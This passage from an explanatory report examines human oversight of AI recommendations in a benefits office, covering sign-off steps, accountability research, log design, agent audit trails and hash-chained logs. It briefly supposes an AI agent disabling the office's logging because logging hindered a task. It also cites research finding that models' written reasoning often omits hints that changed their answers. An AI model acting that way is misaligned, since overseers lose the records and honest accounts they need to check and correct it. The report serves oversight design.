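A warning can also become less useful without any change to the software. Overrides of one Mayo alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. The technical team found no fault in the alert, but the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert no longer fitted the way staff worked. A new benefit rule could make the office's income check outdated in the same way, so the owner should review it whenever the rules change, as well as on the scheduled date.

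## Steps that make a person answer for the decision

The caseworker in March could dismiss the warning about the payslips without acting on it. An organisation can remove that option by adding a required step, so that the software won't accept a decision until the caseworker has recorded her own view, opened a document, given a reason, signed her name or got a colleague's agreement.

Every step takes time. One extra minute on each of the benefits office's 1,000 weekly claims adds almost 17 hours a week, nearly half of a full-time job. Adding that minute only to the 78 claims that the strict warning setting flags takes an hour and 18 minutes. The choice of which claims get a step therefore matters at least as much as the type of step.

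### Recording a view before seeing the advice

The caseworker reads the file and enters her decision and an income figure before the recommendation appears. She has to assess the claim unaided, so the model saves her little or no time. The log records her decisions before and after she sees the recommendation, with the time of each. A later reviewer can therefore see whether the advice changed her mind and, once someone has established the right answer, whether the change was for the better. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), suggests this step for detecting automation bias in tasks that are not urgent.

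Recording a first decision becomes a formality if caseworkers enter "pay" on every claim and then switch to whatever the model recommends. The log would show a run of identical first decisions, each entered within seconds.

Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, meaning designs that make people think before they can proceed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of them that later work still cites. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

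| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% | |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the advice was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise criticizes the steps for reducing reliance on correct advice.

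That trade would do more harm than good across the whole benefits office. A gain of 19 points on 50 wrong recommendations would prevent nine or ten errors a week, but a loss of five points on 950 sound ones would add 47 or 48. On the 78 flagged claims, 30 of which have wrong recommendations, the same rates would prevent about six errors and add two or three. These figures are rough, because caseworkers would not behave exactly like people judging photographs of meals, and the five-point loss is inferred from averages. But a forcing step is clearly more useful where wrong advice is common.

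The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an independent first answer to a 30-second delay. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. In that half of the sample, the share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Reviewers should also be able to say in their first decision that they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to a language model's advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. They answered more questions but got fewer right. The office's form should therefore offer the option "the file does not settle this" before it shows the recommendation,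 and choosing it should prompt a request for the missing document.

### Later tests with language models

Forcing steps have had less encouraging results when tested on text from language models. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). Three of the five contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

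According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. People who did it overrelied significantly less than those who did the what-if exercise. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no exercise differed significantly from having none. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, but those who did it had the highest rate of overreliance, so staff opinion is a poor way to choose between steps.

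*Who Does What?* also cites work suggesting that such steps can make automation bias worse. The main reason to require an independent first decision on flagged claims, and perhaps on a small random sample, is now the record it leaves rather than any proven gain in accuracy.

### Opening the source and giving a reason

Requiring the caseworker to open the payslip adds about a minute to her work if the payslip is next to the income figure. The log then also records the document's name and when she opened and closed it. She can get around the step by opening the payslip and closing it without reading it.

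Just telling people to check does very little. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students, alone or in pairs, performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted gauges that the students knew to be accurate. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told in training that they must verify each one. Neither measure made a significant difference, and participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

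Participants who learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had ordinary training. The training did not affect how many events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

A more demanding version of the step might ask the caseworker to copy a figure from the payslip, such as regular pay without extras. She would have to find the line, and a later reviewer could compare her figure with the document. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would work only for errors the office had anticipated.

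Writing a reason takes a minute or two, and it is the only one of the five steps that addresses what the tribunal asked in October. It becomes a formality when the software offers a menu with "agree with recommendation" at the top, or when caseworkers paste the same sentence into every claim. A useful reason includes a fact, its source and the rule that makes it relevant, such as "March payslip lists a single payment of back wages, so I left it out of monthly income."

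The EDPS paper says that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output. If only rejections need an explanation, a caseworker with forty claims to clear can save time by accepting the model's output. The office should ask for a reason on flagged claims whether the caseworker accepts or rejects the output. She may have clicked first and come up with the reason afterwards, so a later reviewer should check it against the file instead of assuming it describes her thinking.

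### Signing, and asking a colleague to agree

A signature takes a second and identifies whom to question. It says nothing about the quality of the check, even when the signatory is an expert. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, moderately experienced radiologists were right only 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. All of them could have signed in good faith. (Police officers who sign AI-drafted reports raise a similar problem.)

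The statement a caseworker has to sign can be too broad. "I have checked this recommendation" covers the claimant's identity, address, household and income, so a caseworker who checked only the income has to sign a false statement or stop work. A narrower statement, such as "I compared the income figure with the March payslip", is easier to sign truthfully and easier to disprove. Caseworkers will still sign it automatically if it appears forty times a day.

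Requiring a second person to agree takes much more staff time. If that person decides each claim afresh, the office needs ten caseworkers instead of five. Having them review only the 78 flagged claims would take about two extra working days a week.

A colleague's review helps more if it is independent. Suppose one caseworker catches 20 of the 50 errors. A second who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would catch 12 of the remaining 30, for a total of 32. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same errors, and there may be none if the second person sees the first decision and clicks "agree".

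In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. This is discouraging for shared monitoring, but the experiment was a weak test of independent review because only the pilot could respond to events and the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems. Sharing the task may also make each person feel less responsible. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports a role-play experiment in which complacency made people less willing to check AI output, and this effect was stronger when they depended on teammates to complete the task.

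The EDPS paper distinguishes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, the second person confirms or challenges the first decision. In the parallel version, each person decides without knowing the other's view. The parallel version is better suited to catching the model's errors, provided the log keeps both decisions as entered and the office has a rule for settling disagreements. Otherwise, a junior caseworker may learn to change her answer to match her senior colleague's.

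### When expecting to answer improves thinking

All these steps work partly by making people expect questions about their decisions. Bovens argued that this expectation may lead them to take more care, but psychologists have found that the effect depends on the questions and on who will ask them.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or amplify it. They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if the audience:

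- has views that the person does not know
- cares about accuracy
- is interested in how the person decided, and not only in the result
- is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask

A person who has already committed to a decision tends to defend it, so a sign-off that appears after the caseworker at the benefits office has chosen "refuse" comes too late. She should know when she opens the claim that someone may ask her to explain her decision.

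The audience's views matter because people can satisfy a known audience by agreeing with it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people at work generally know their managers, so an audience with unknown views is unusual there. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. If caseworkers know that their manager dislikes overpayments, expecting her review may make them refuse more often without reading payslips any better. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

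Skitka, Mosier and Burdick applied the idea to automated advice in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission in a simulated flight task. An earlier experiment in Skitka's NASA report supports this finding. Among 39 students with an automated aid, those who felt it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

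Professional pilots were harder to influence. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. The result suggests that adding a line to a form may not make people feel accountable.

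The newest evidence, from six experiments by Le and Kunz, concerns generative AI. The 1,370 participants took roles such as using AI-written drafts to prepare social media posts for a client. In the first experiment, some participants were told that they were responsible for verifying the drafts, that a manager would review the work and that they would have to justify themselves. Participants with less accountability were more complacent and more willing to approve output containing errors. High workload combined with complex tasks strengthened the effect on complacency, which is a concern for an office with a target of forty claims a day. The jobs were imagined, and several of the outcomes were tendencies that participants reported, not checking that the researchers observed.

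Le and Kunz also disagree with the older research about whether people should answer for their process or their results. Lerner and Tetlock favoured an audience interested in the process, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that support this view but notes blind spots in them. Le and Kunz found that making people answer for results did more to stop complacency from leading them to accept wrong output. They suggest that people who answer for a process may mistake following the procedure for careful judgement.

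Both concerns apply to the benefits office. Judging caseworkers only by results would punish someone who made a reasonable decision on a misleading file, and the result of an appeal may take seven months to arrive. But a supervisor who asks only "Did you open the payslip?" invites the empty compliance that Le and Kunz describe. A better question about process is "Which payments did you count as regular, and why?", because the caseworker can't answer it well without having read the payslip. Someone should also check the log and tell the caseworker whether the answer was right.

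It is unclear how long these effects last, because most of the experiments were short. Wilkins notes that they may need frequent renewal.

### Reminding people that the system logs them

An interface can also remind people that they are identifiable. Anthony Vance, who studied habituation to security warnings, worked on this idea with Lowry and Eggett in papers published in 2013 and 2015. They wanted to stop employees from looking up records without permission. Their designs included displaying the user's identity, stating that the system was logging the activity and indicating that someone would review it.

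In the 2015 study, people who used a sensitive records system at a large organisation looked at versions of the screen and read scenarios about breaking the access rules. The reminders increased their sense of accountability and reduced their stated intention to break the rules. The studies measured intentions, not what people did at work.

Unauthorised access is also a poor comparison for careless review. An employee who looks up a neighbour's record knows she is breaking a rule, so the prospect of discovery may deter her. The caseworker in March was hurrying through a claim and probably did not think she was doing anything wrong. A notice that the system logs her name does not give her more time or show her where to look, and she may stop noticing it if it never changes.

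Such a notice may still be worth adding, because staff ought to know what the office records about them. It should also be true. If caseworkers are told that supervisors review decisions but never hear from one, they will soon stop believing the notice.

### How a signature can shift the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. The sign-off at the benefits office puts the caseworker in this position because it names the caseworker and nobody else who contributed to the decision.

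In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they lend legitimacy to flawed systems and shift responsibility from agencies and their suppliers to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight.

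Green's argument is strong, and the weak results for forcing steps support it. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" while a person remains formally responsible. But the argument does not show that holding someone to a signature is always unfair, since fairness depends on the conditions in which they signed. A caseworker bears some responsibility if she had the payslips, enough time and the freedom to disagree, but signed without looking at the payslips.

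### The conditions for a fair sign-off

The EDPS paper takes four necessary conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues and adds measures that organisations should take, including allowing enough time for review. It does not put the burden of meeting them on the individual operator. Applied to the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the caseworker needs | Evidence for a later reviewer |
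|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A way to reject the recommendation or hold the claim that is as quick as accepting it | Timed tests of each option |
| Relevant information | The payslips, and the reason for the recommendation | The documents available on her screen |
| Power to disagree | Authority to reject advice without permission or fear of punishment | Written authority, and how managers treated past rejections |
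| Intentions that fit the role | Goals that put correct decisions before volume | Her targets and appraisal criteria |
| Time | A caseload that leaves room for a proper check | Measured checking times, beside the daily target |

Time is the easiest of these to test. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, forty claims take ten hours, so even a conscientious caseworker who has to finish them in a day will falsely sign off some as carefully checked. An employer in Colorado would need similar evidence to rebut the presumption that an AI output influenced a decision.

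Formal authority to override an algorithm is not enough either. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override its classifications, but the EDPS paper reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A log of those decisions would have shown an adviser's name beside each classification but not the manager's instruction.

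Human review failed in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data with welfare records to find overpayments, because staff were not motivated to do it properly. They were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued, and many processed notices without proper review. In a European Commission study, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests before fairness even when nobody had stated those interests, which suggests that the pressure need not be explicit. Training a caseworker to care about claimants will therefore achieve little if her appraisal measures only how many claims she clears.

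The EDPS paper also says that organisations should not use operators as scapegoats and should investigate the whole system after a failure. For the cleaner's claim, that means asking why the model misread back pay, why the caseworker had so little time, and why she did not open the payslips.

The sign-off screen could offer two options for each check, such as "I compared the income figure with the payslip" and "I could not complete this check". The second would come with a choice of reasons, such as lack of time, a missing document or uncertainty about the rule. Choosing it would send the claim to a colleague and would not count against the caseworker's target. Each week, the manager would sign a statement of how many claims each person had handled and how much time the schedule allowed for them. This design is untested, and caseworkers may avoid the second option if they suspect that someone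 is counting how often they use it. But it would record the manager's contribution beside the caseworker's, which Bovens's individual accountability requires.

If the office can't meet the conditions, it should stop collecting the signatures. The EDPS paper recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations treat the system as if it were deciding on its own. The office would then log these claims as decided on the model's recommendation without a human check. Where the law requires a person to decide, the office would be admitting in its own log that it had broken the law, and it would need a smaller caseload or more staff to fix the problem.

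## What to record

The tribunal could not tell from the office's log entry why the caseworker had treated one payment of back wages as monthly income. The simplest way to avoid such a gap is to list the questions a later reviewer is likely to ask and give each one a field in the log.

Many logs hold only enough to replay a decision, which means putting the same inputs through the same model to get the same output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluating a decision, for which a reviewer also has to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task and whether the conditions for overriding it were met. Solozobov worked mainly on fraud detection and has not yet tested the proposed fields on real reviews, but the distinction fits the March entry well, because even a perfect replay would only have repeated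 the wrong recommendation.

### A complete entry

Suppose the office had kept a fuller log in March and had asked the caseworker for her own view before showing her the recommendation. The income limit is £1,400 a month. The claimant's application form gives her usual pay as £1,000, and her March payslip lists £1,000 in wages and £1,050 in back wages. The entry might look like this:

| Question | Entry for the claim |
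|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | Copies of the application form, the February and March payslips and the bank statement, with the office's instructions to the model |
| Which documents did it retrieve? | Income rules, 2026 edition, section 4 (regular earnings) |
| Which version and settings ran? | Model release of 10 February 2026; instructions version 12; temperature 0; income check version 3, which flags any rise above 100% |
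| What did it return? | "Refuse. Monthly income of £2,050 is above the limit of £1,400." |
| What was the caseworker's view beforehand? | Pay. Income £1,000, from the application form. Entered at 16:07 |
| What warnings did the screen display? | From 16:08, at the foot of the page: "AI recommendations can be wrong." Beside the income figure: "This month's income is more than double last month's. Check the payslips." Neither required a response |
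| What did she do? | Opened the application form at 16:05. Did not open the payslips. Chose "refuse" |
| Who decided, and when? | Caseworker's name; 27 March 2026, 16:10 |
| Why? | "Over the income limit, as recommended." |

The tribunal could now follow most of what happened. The model had the March payslip, which listed the back wages separately. It retrieved the section of the rules on regular earnings but not the next section, which excludes one-off back pay. The caseworker intended to pay the claim. She then saw the recommendation and the warning together, and refused the claim two minutes later without opening the payslips. Her reason indicates that she took the income figure from the model.

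The entry doesn't show whether the missing section of the rules caused the model's mistake, since a model can also fail to apply a rule it has retrieved. It also doesn't show why the caseworker preferred the model's figure to the claimant's, but the tribunal could ask her that directly. After seven months, that question is much easier to answer than a general request to account for the refusal.

The log should include the settings because an error can come from a threshold as well as from a model. In an example from Solozobov, a payment scores 0.72 for fraud risk, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review, and goes through. If it turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs both numbers to work out whether the score was wrong or the threshold was too high. At the benefits office, managers can also use the recorded version to find other claims to recheck.

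An office that rents its model can log only the version details that the supplier discloses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the same limitation in recruitment software, which they studied with an Italian bank.

A log of inputs is also limited to what the model received, which may differ from what it should have received. If a scanner had cut off the line about back wages, the log would contain the damaged copy and every field would still be complete. A reviewer could find the error only by comparing that copy with the claimant's own payslip.

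### Removing one field at a time

One way to test whether a field is worth keeping is to delete it and see which explanations of the decision a reviewer can no longer tell apart.

| Field removed | What the tribunal could no longer tell |
|---|---|
| Documents the model received | Whether the model misread the March payslip or never had it |
| Documents it retrieved | Whether it misapplied the back-pay rule or worked without it |
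| Version and settings | Whether the office has since replaced the faulty version, and which other claims it affected |
| Output | Whether the £2,050 came from the model or from the caseworker |
| Caseworker's view beforehand | Whether the recommendation changed her decision or she would have refused anyway |
| Displayed warnings | Whether she passed over a warning or never received one |
| Her actions | Whether she misread the payslips or did not open them |
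| Her name | Whom to question |
| Times | Whether she entered her own view before or after she saw the recommendation |
| Her reason | Whether she relied on the model's figure or had some other ground for refusing |

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, states the same idea more formally for yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. A record can settle such a question only if it contains the legal category of each event and the relation between events on which the answer depends. A log that shows only that a system sent a file at 14:00 has neither, because it does not identify the contents as protected or the destination as external.

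Janssen also asks whether a person was able to intervene. A bare log shows that the system acted, but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it. Similarly, the sample entry shows that the caseworker took two minutes, but not how long she could have taken. A reviewer could count her other decisions that day from the log, but the office would also have to keep a dated copy of the target of forty claims and of her authority to reject recommendations.

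Janssen calls these contents necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have all of them and still be false. The report describes a planned experiment in which one panel of experts would get a bare log, a second would get a log with the relations added, and a third would get a log with both relations and legal categories. Without results, which are not yet available, the criterion is close to a truism, because reviewers obviously cannot use a log to answer a question about something it omits. In practice, the criterion is useful as a checklist before anyone builds the log.

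### Why the warning and the first view matter

Designers are probably most likely to omit the displayed warning and the caseworker's first view, because neither is needed to process a claim.

Suppose caseworkers follow 30 of the model's 50 wrong recommendations in a week. If their first views show that they had already made the same mistake on 18 of those claims, the recommendations changed only 12 decisions. The two groups need different remedies. The 18 mistakes that caseworkers made on their own suggest that they don't understand a rule, and a better warning about the model would do little to fix that.

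The warning field also divides the 30 claims by whether the screen showed a warning. If it showed one on 20 of them, the office has to find out why caseworkers did not act on it. On the other ten, the checks missed the error, so caseworkers saw no warning. Without this field, the office might make its warnings more prominent when it should be writing new checks.

The log should hold the wording of the warning, because a code such as "W17" doesn't show what the warning said if someone has since edited the message. It should also list the checks that ran and found nothing. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a claim with no warning passed the income check or the check never ran. The first view needs separate entries for "not asked" and "asked, but unsure", since a blank could mean either.

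If caseworkers were asked for a first view only on flagged claims, they would soon learn that the request is a warning, and their first views would no longer reflect what they think of an ordinary claim. Asking on a random sample of other claims as well makes the request a weaker sign that a claim has been flagged.

Even with both fields, the log shows that a warning was displayed, not that anyone read it. The same is true of logged overrides of the model's advice. Solozobov concedes that the proposed record cannot distinguish a substantive human review from a ceremonial one.

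### Why rerunning the model is not enough

If an organisation saves storage by keeping only the inputs and rerunning a language model when someone complains, the model can easily produce a different answer from the one the caseworker saw.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same each time.

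In practice, the model's output often isn't the same each time, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

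In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. When they rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. This change makes the model slower, and only someone who controls the server can make it. A fixed random seed, which some suppliers offer, does not solve the problem because it controls the random choice of tokens, not the rounding.

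The model may also have changed by October. A supplier can release a new version under an old name, retire the March version or edit instructions that the customer never sees. The retrieved documents can change too, so a rerun in October might fetch an edition of the income rules that was not in force in March.

The office should therefore store the output exactly as it appeared on screen. A thousand one-page recommendations a week take up a few megabytes, far less than the scanned payslips. Solozobov allows for lightweight, sampled and full records. A division like this is sensible for systems that make millions of decisions, but it is risky for benefits. Nobody knows in advance which refusals claimants will appeal, so every refusal, at least, needs the full record.

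### Reasons written by the model

Many systems give a reason with each recommendation, but that reason may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, so a log that records it as the explanation of what the model did may be wrong.

A model's written reasoning can look complete but omit what decided its answer. In the best-known test of this, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

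Solozobov raises the same problem for AI agents, whose written reasons may cite constraints that did not affect what they did. He proposes tying each reason to a check that ordinary software carried out. In the cleaner's claim, a small program could compare the income figure with the limit and log that £2,050 is more than £1,400. A reviewer could be certain that this comparison took place, but the log would not show where the £2,050 came from, which is the part the model got wrong.

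To find out what influenced the recommendation, the office can change the input and compare the results. It could run the claim 20 times with the back wages on the payslip and 20 times without them, using the February release if the supplier still offers it. If the model recommends refusal 19 times with the payment and never without it, the payment very probably mattered. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation, but it only shows how the model tends to behave and can't establish what happened on one occasion in March.

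The log should include the reasons the model gave, even if they played no part in its calculation, because the caseworker read them and a tribunal may want to know what persuaded her. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Labelling the field "explanation displayed" instead of "reason for recommendation" would prevent some misunderstanding.

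### When agents share the work

So far the office has used one model that gives one recommendation. An agent works through a task in steps and may hand parts of it to other agents. Suppose the office replaces its model with a coordinating agent that delegates the income calculation.

| Step | Started by | Task and limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caseworker | Assess the claim; may read the file but not contact the claimant | Refuse |
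| 2 | Step 1 | Find monthly income; may read payslips only | £2,050 |
| 3 | Step 2 | List the payments on the March payslip | Wages £1,000; back wages £1,050 |
| 4 | Step 1 | Compare income with the limit | £650 over |

The agent in step 3 read the payslip correctly. The mistake came in step 2, which added the two payments and dropped the label "back wages". If the log held only the final recommendation, the office would probably conclude that its software could not read payslips, and would fix the wrong part.

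Solozobov gives three reasons why an ordinary log is inadequate for multi-agent systems. There is no single moment of decision to record, because the outcome emerges from the whole chain of agents. The evidence is scattered, since each agent may keep its own log in its own format and discard its working notes when it finishes. Responsibility is unclear, because the coordinating agent has authority over the task but can see little of how the others carry it out.

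The proposed remedies resemble the table. Each step's record contains the task, the limits on what the agent could do, which part of the result the step produced, and an identifier that links the step to the one that started it. The links are the easiest items to add and perhaps the most useful, because without them an investigator would have to match up four separate logs by timestamp.

Solozobov rates how many of the paper's six groups of fields different systems can supply. A system of fixed rules supplies five without any extra logging, and a system of several agents supplies none. With these remedies, four would be partly available for agents, but the model's internal logic and the boundary between one decision and another would still be unavailable. These are Solozobov's own judgments, not measurements. The ratings for agents apply only to systems in which agents delegate to one another,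 so a single agent with a fixed set of tools may be much easier to log.

A log should record what information each agent's action drew on, because two steps that are harmless by themselves can be harmful together. In an example from Janssen, one agent at a company is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. If the log records only those actions, reviewers can see that both were permitted, but not whether the message passed information from the papers to the traders.

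To establish that an agent was authorised to act, the record must show who granted the permission, what it covered and whether anyone had withdrawn it by the time the agent used it. A list of current permissions is not enough, because they may have changed since the agent acted.

Developers can also log the plans an agent rejected and the retrieved text that seems to have influenced its choice. These records are useful for finding faults, but much of their content is the model's own account of its work and has the weakness already described. The agent's calls to other software, with the exact data sent and received, are stronger evidence because ordinary software can record them as they happen. A short list of these calls on the caseworker's screen would also let her see what the agent did without approving every step.

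If another company's service performs one of the steps, the office can log what it sent and what came back, but it can't make the supplier reveal what happened in between. Whoever runs the coordinating software is best placed to keep the combined record, and the contract should make that responsibility explicit.

### The technical standards are unfinished

Two standards on AI logging that might give organisations an official list of fields were still unfinished in June 2026. They are the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, in which "pr" marks a draft. National standards bodies had from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026 to vote on a draft of the international standard, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached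 the final-draft stage and that the European one had only just gone out for formal comment.

A final draft normally goes to a yes-or-no vote without further technical changes, so the contents of ISO/IEC 24970 are unlikely to change much. European adoption may take longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue record from the earlier voting stage, gives a European publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, suppliers will have less than six months to apply the standard before the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.

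Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European standard refers to it and maps it to the AI Act. The mapping matters because a supplier that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference for one such standard, EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). But EN 18286 concerns quality management, so following it does not show that a system's logs are adequate.

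The drafts cover some of what a later reviewer needs. According to the contents list in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, the international draft separates required from recommended information and sets out what should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, changes in the model's behaviour and actions by human overseers. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), adds events that help the organisation using a system to monitor it. However, it is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, and its only separate heading for people who review outputs concerns remote biometric identification. A benefits office will probably still have to add its own requirement to record the caseworker's first view and her reason.

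Compliance checklists have a similar gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes an audit trail check under human oversight, which requires the system to record its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs. The office's original entry from March could pass this check if nobody could alter it unnoticed.

A better test before buying a system is to ask the supplier to process one invented claim with a known error. Someone who did not see the claim being processed then tries to answer the nine questions in the sample entry using only the log. If they cannot answer a question, the log is missing a field, which will be much easier to add before the contract is signed than after the first appeal.

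## Keeping the record trustworthy

A complete log entry for the cleaner's claim would embarrass several people, and by October some of them might want to change it. The caseworker might want it to show that she had opened the payslips. Her manager might want the target of forty claims a day removed from the file. The model's supplier might want the recommended income changed from £2,050 to £1,000, which would make the refusal look like the caseworker's mistake. An intruder who had redirected someone's payments would want to remove the evidence. An AI agent with permission to edit the office's software might switch off the logging simply because it interfered with a task.

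Deleting records can serve the same purpose as changing them. In July 2026, the New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI in their copyright case. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they accused the company of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The accusation is unproven, but even an innocent company will struggle to refute one like it if nobody else holds a copy of the logs.

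Stopping every such change is hard because someone has to administer the log. A more realistic aim is a tamper-evident log, which lets a later reviewer detect that someone has changed it.

### Linking entries in a hash chain

A hash function turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

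In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose the log holds only the monthly income that the model gave for each of three claims. For each entry, the software multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new income, divides the sum by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash.

| Entry | Income | Calculation | Hash |
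|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,300 | 1,300 | 303 |
| 2 (the cleaner) | £2,050 | 10 × 303 + 2,050 = 5,080 | 95 |
| 3 | £1,200 | 10 × 95 + 1,200 = 2,150 | 156 |

If someone changes the second income to £1,000, a reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 42, but the log has 95. That person could replace the 95 with 42, but then the third hash should be 623, not 156. They could replace that too and make the log consistent again, but anyone outside the office who had noted 156 as the last hash would know that someone had rewritten the log.

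(The toy rule is easy to cheat, because an income of £1,053 gives the cleaner's entry the same hash as £2,050. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.)

The protection therefore depends on the outside copy of the last hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, chains its log with SHA-256 and supplies the latest hash so that operators can store it elsewhere. According to the paper, only such a copy can expose a privileged user who rewrites the whole log. The copy also exposes someone who deletes entries from the end of the log. The chain alone would not, because the first two entries in the table form a valid chain without the third. If the office emails its last hash to the tribunal every evening, no one can rewrite an entry unnoticed more than a day after it is logged.

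### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

To check the March entry against a hash from October, the tribunal would have to recalculate the chain from all of the roughly 30,000 entries in between. A computer can do that quickly, but the office would have to hand over thousands of other people's claims.

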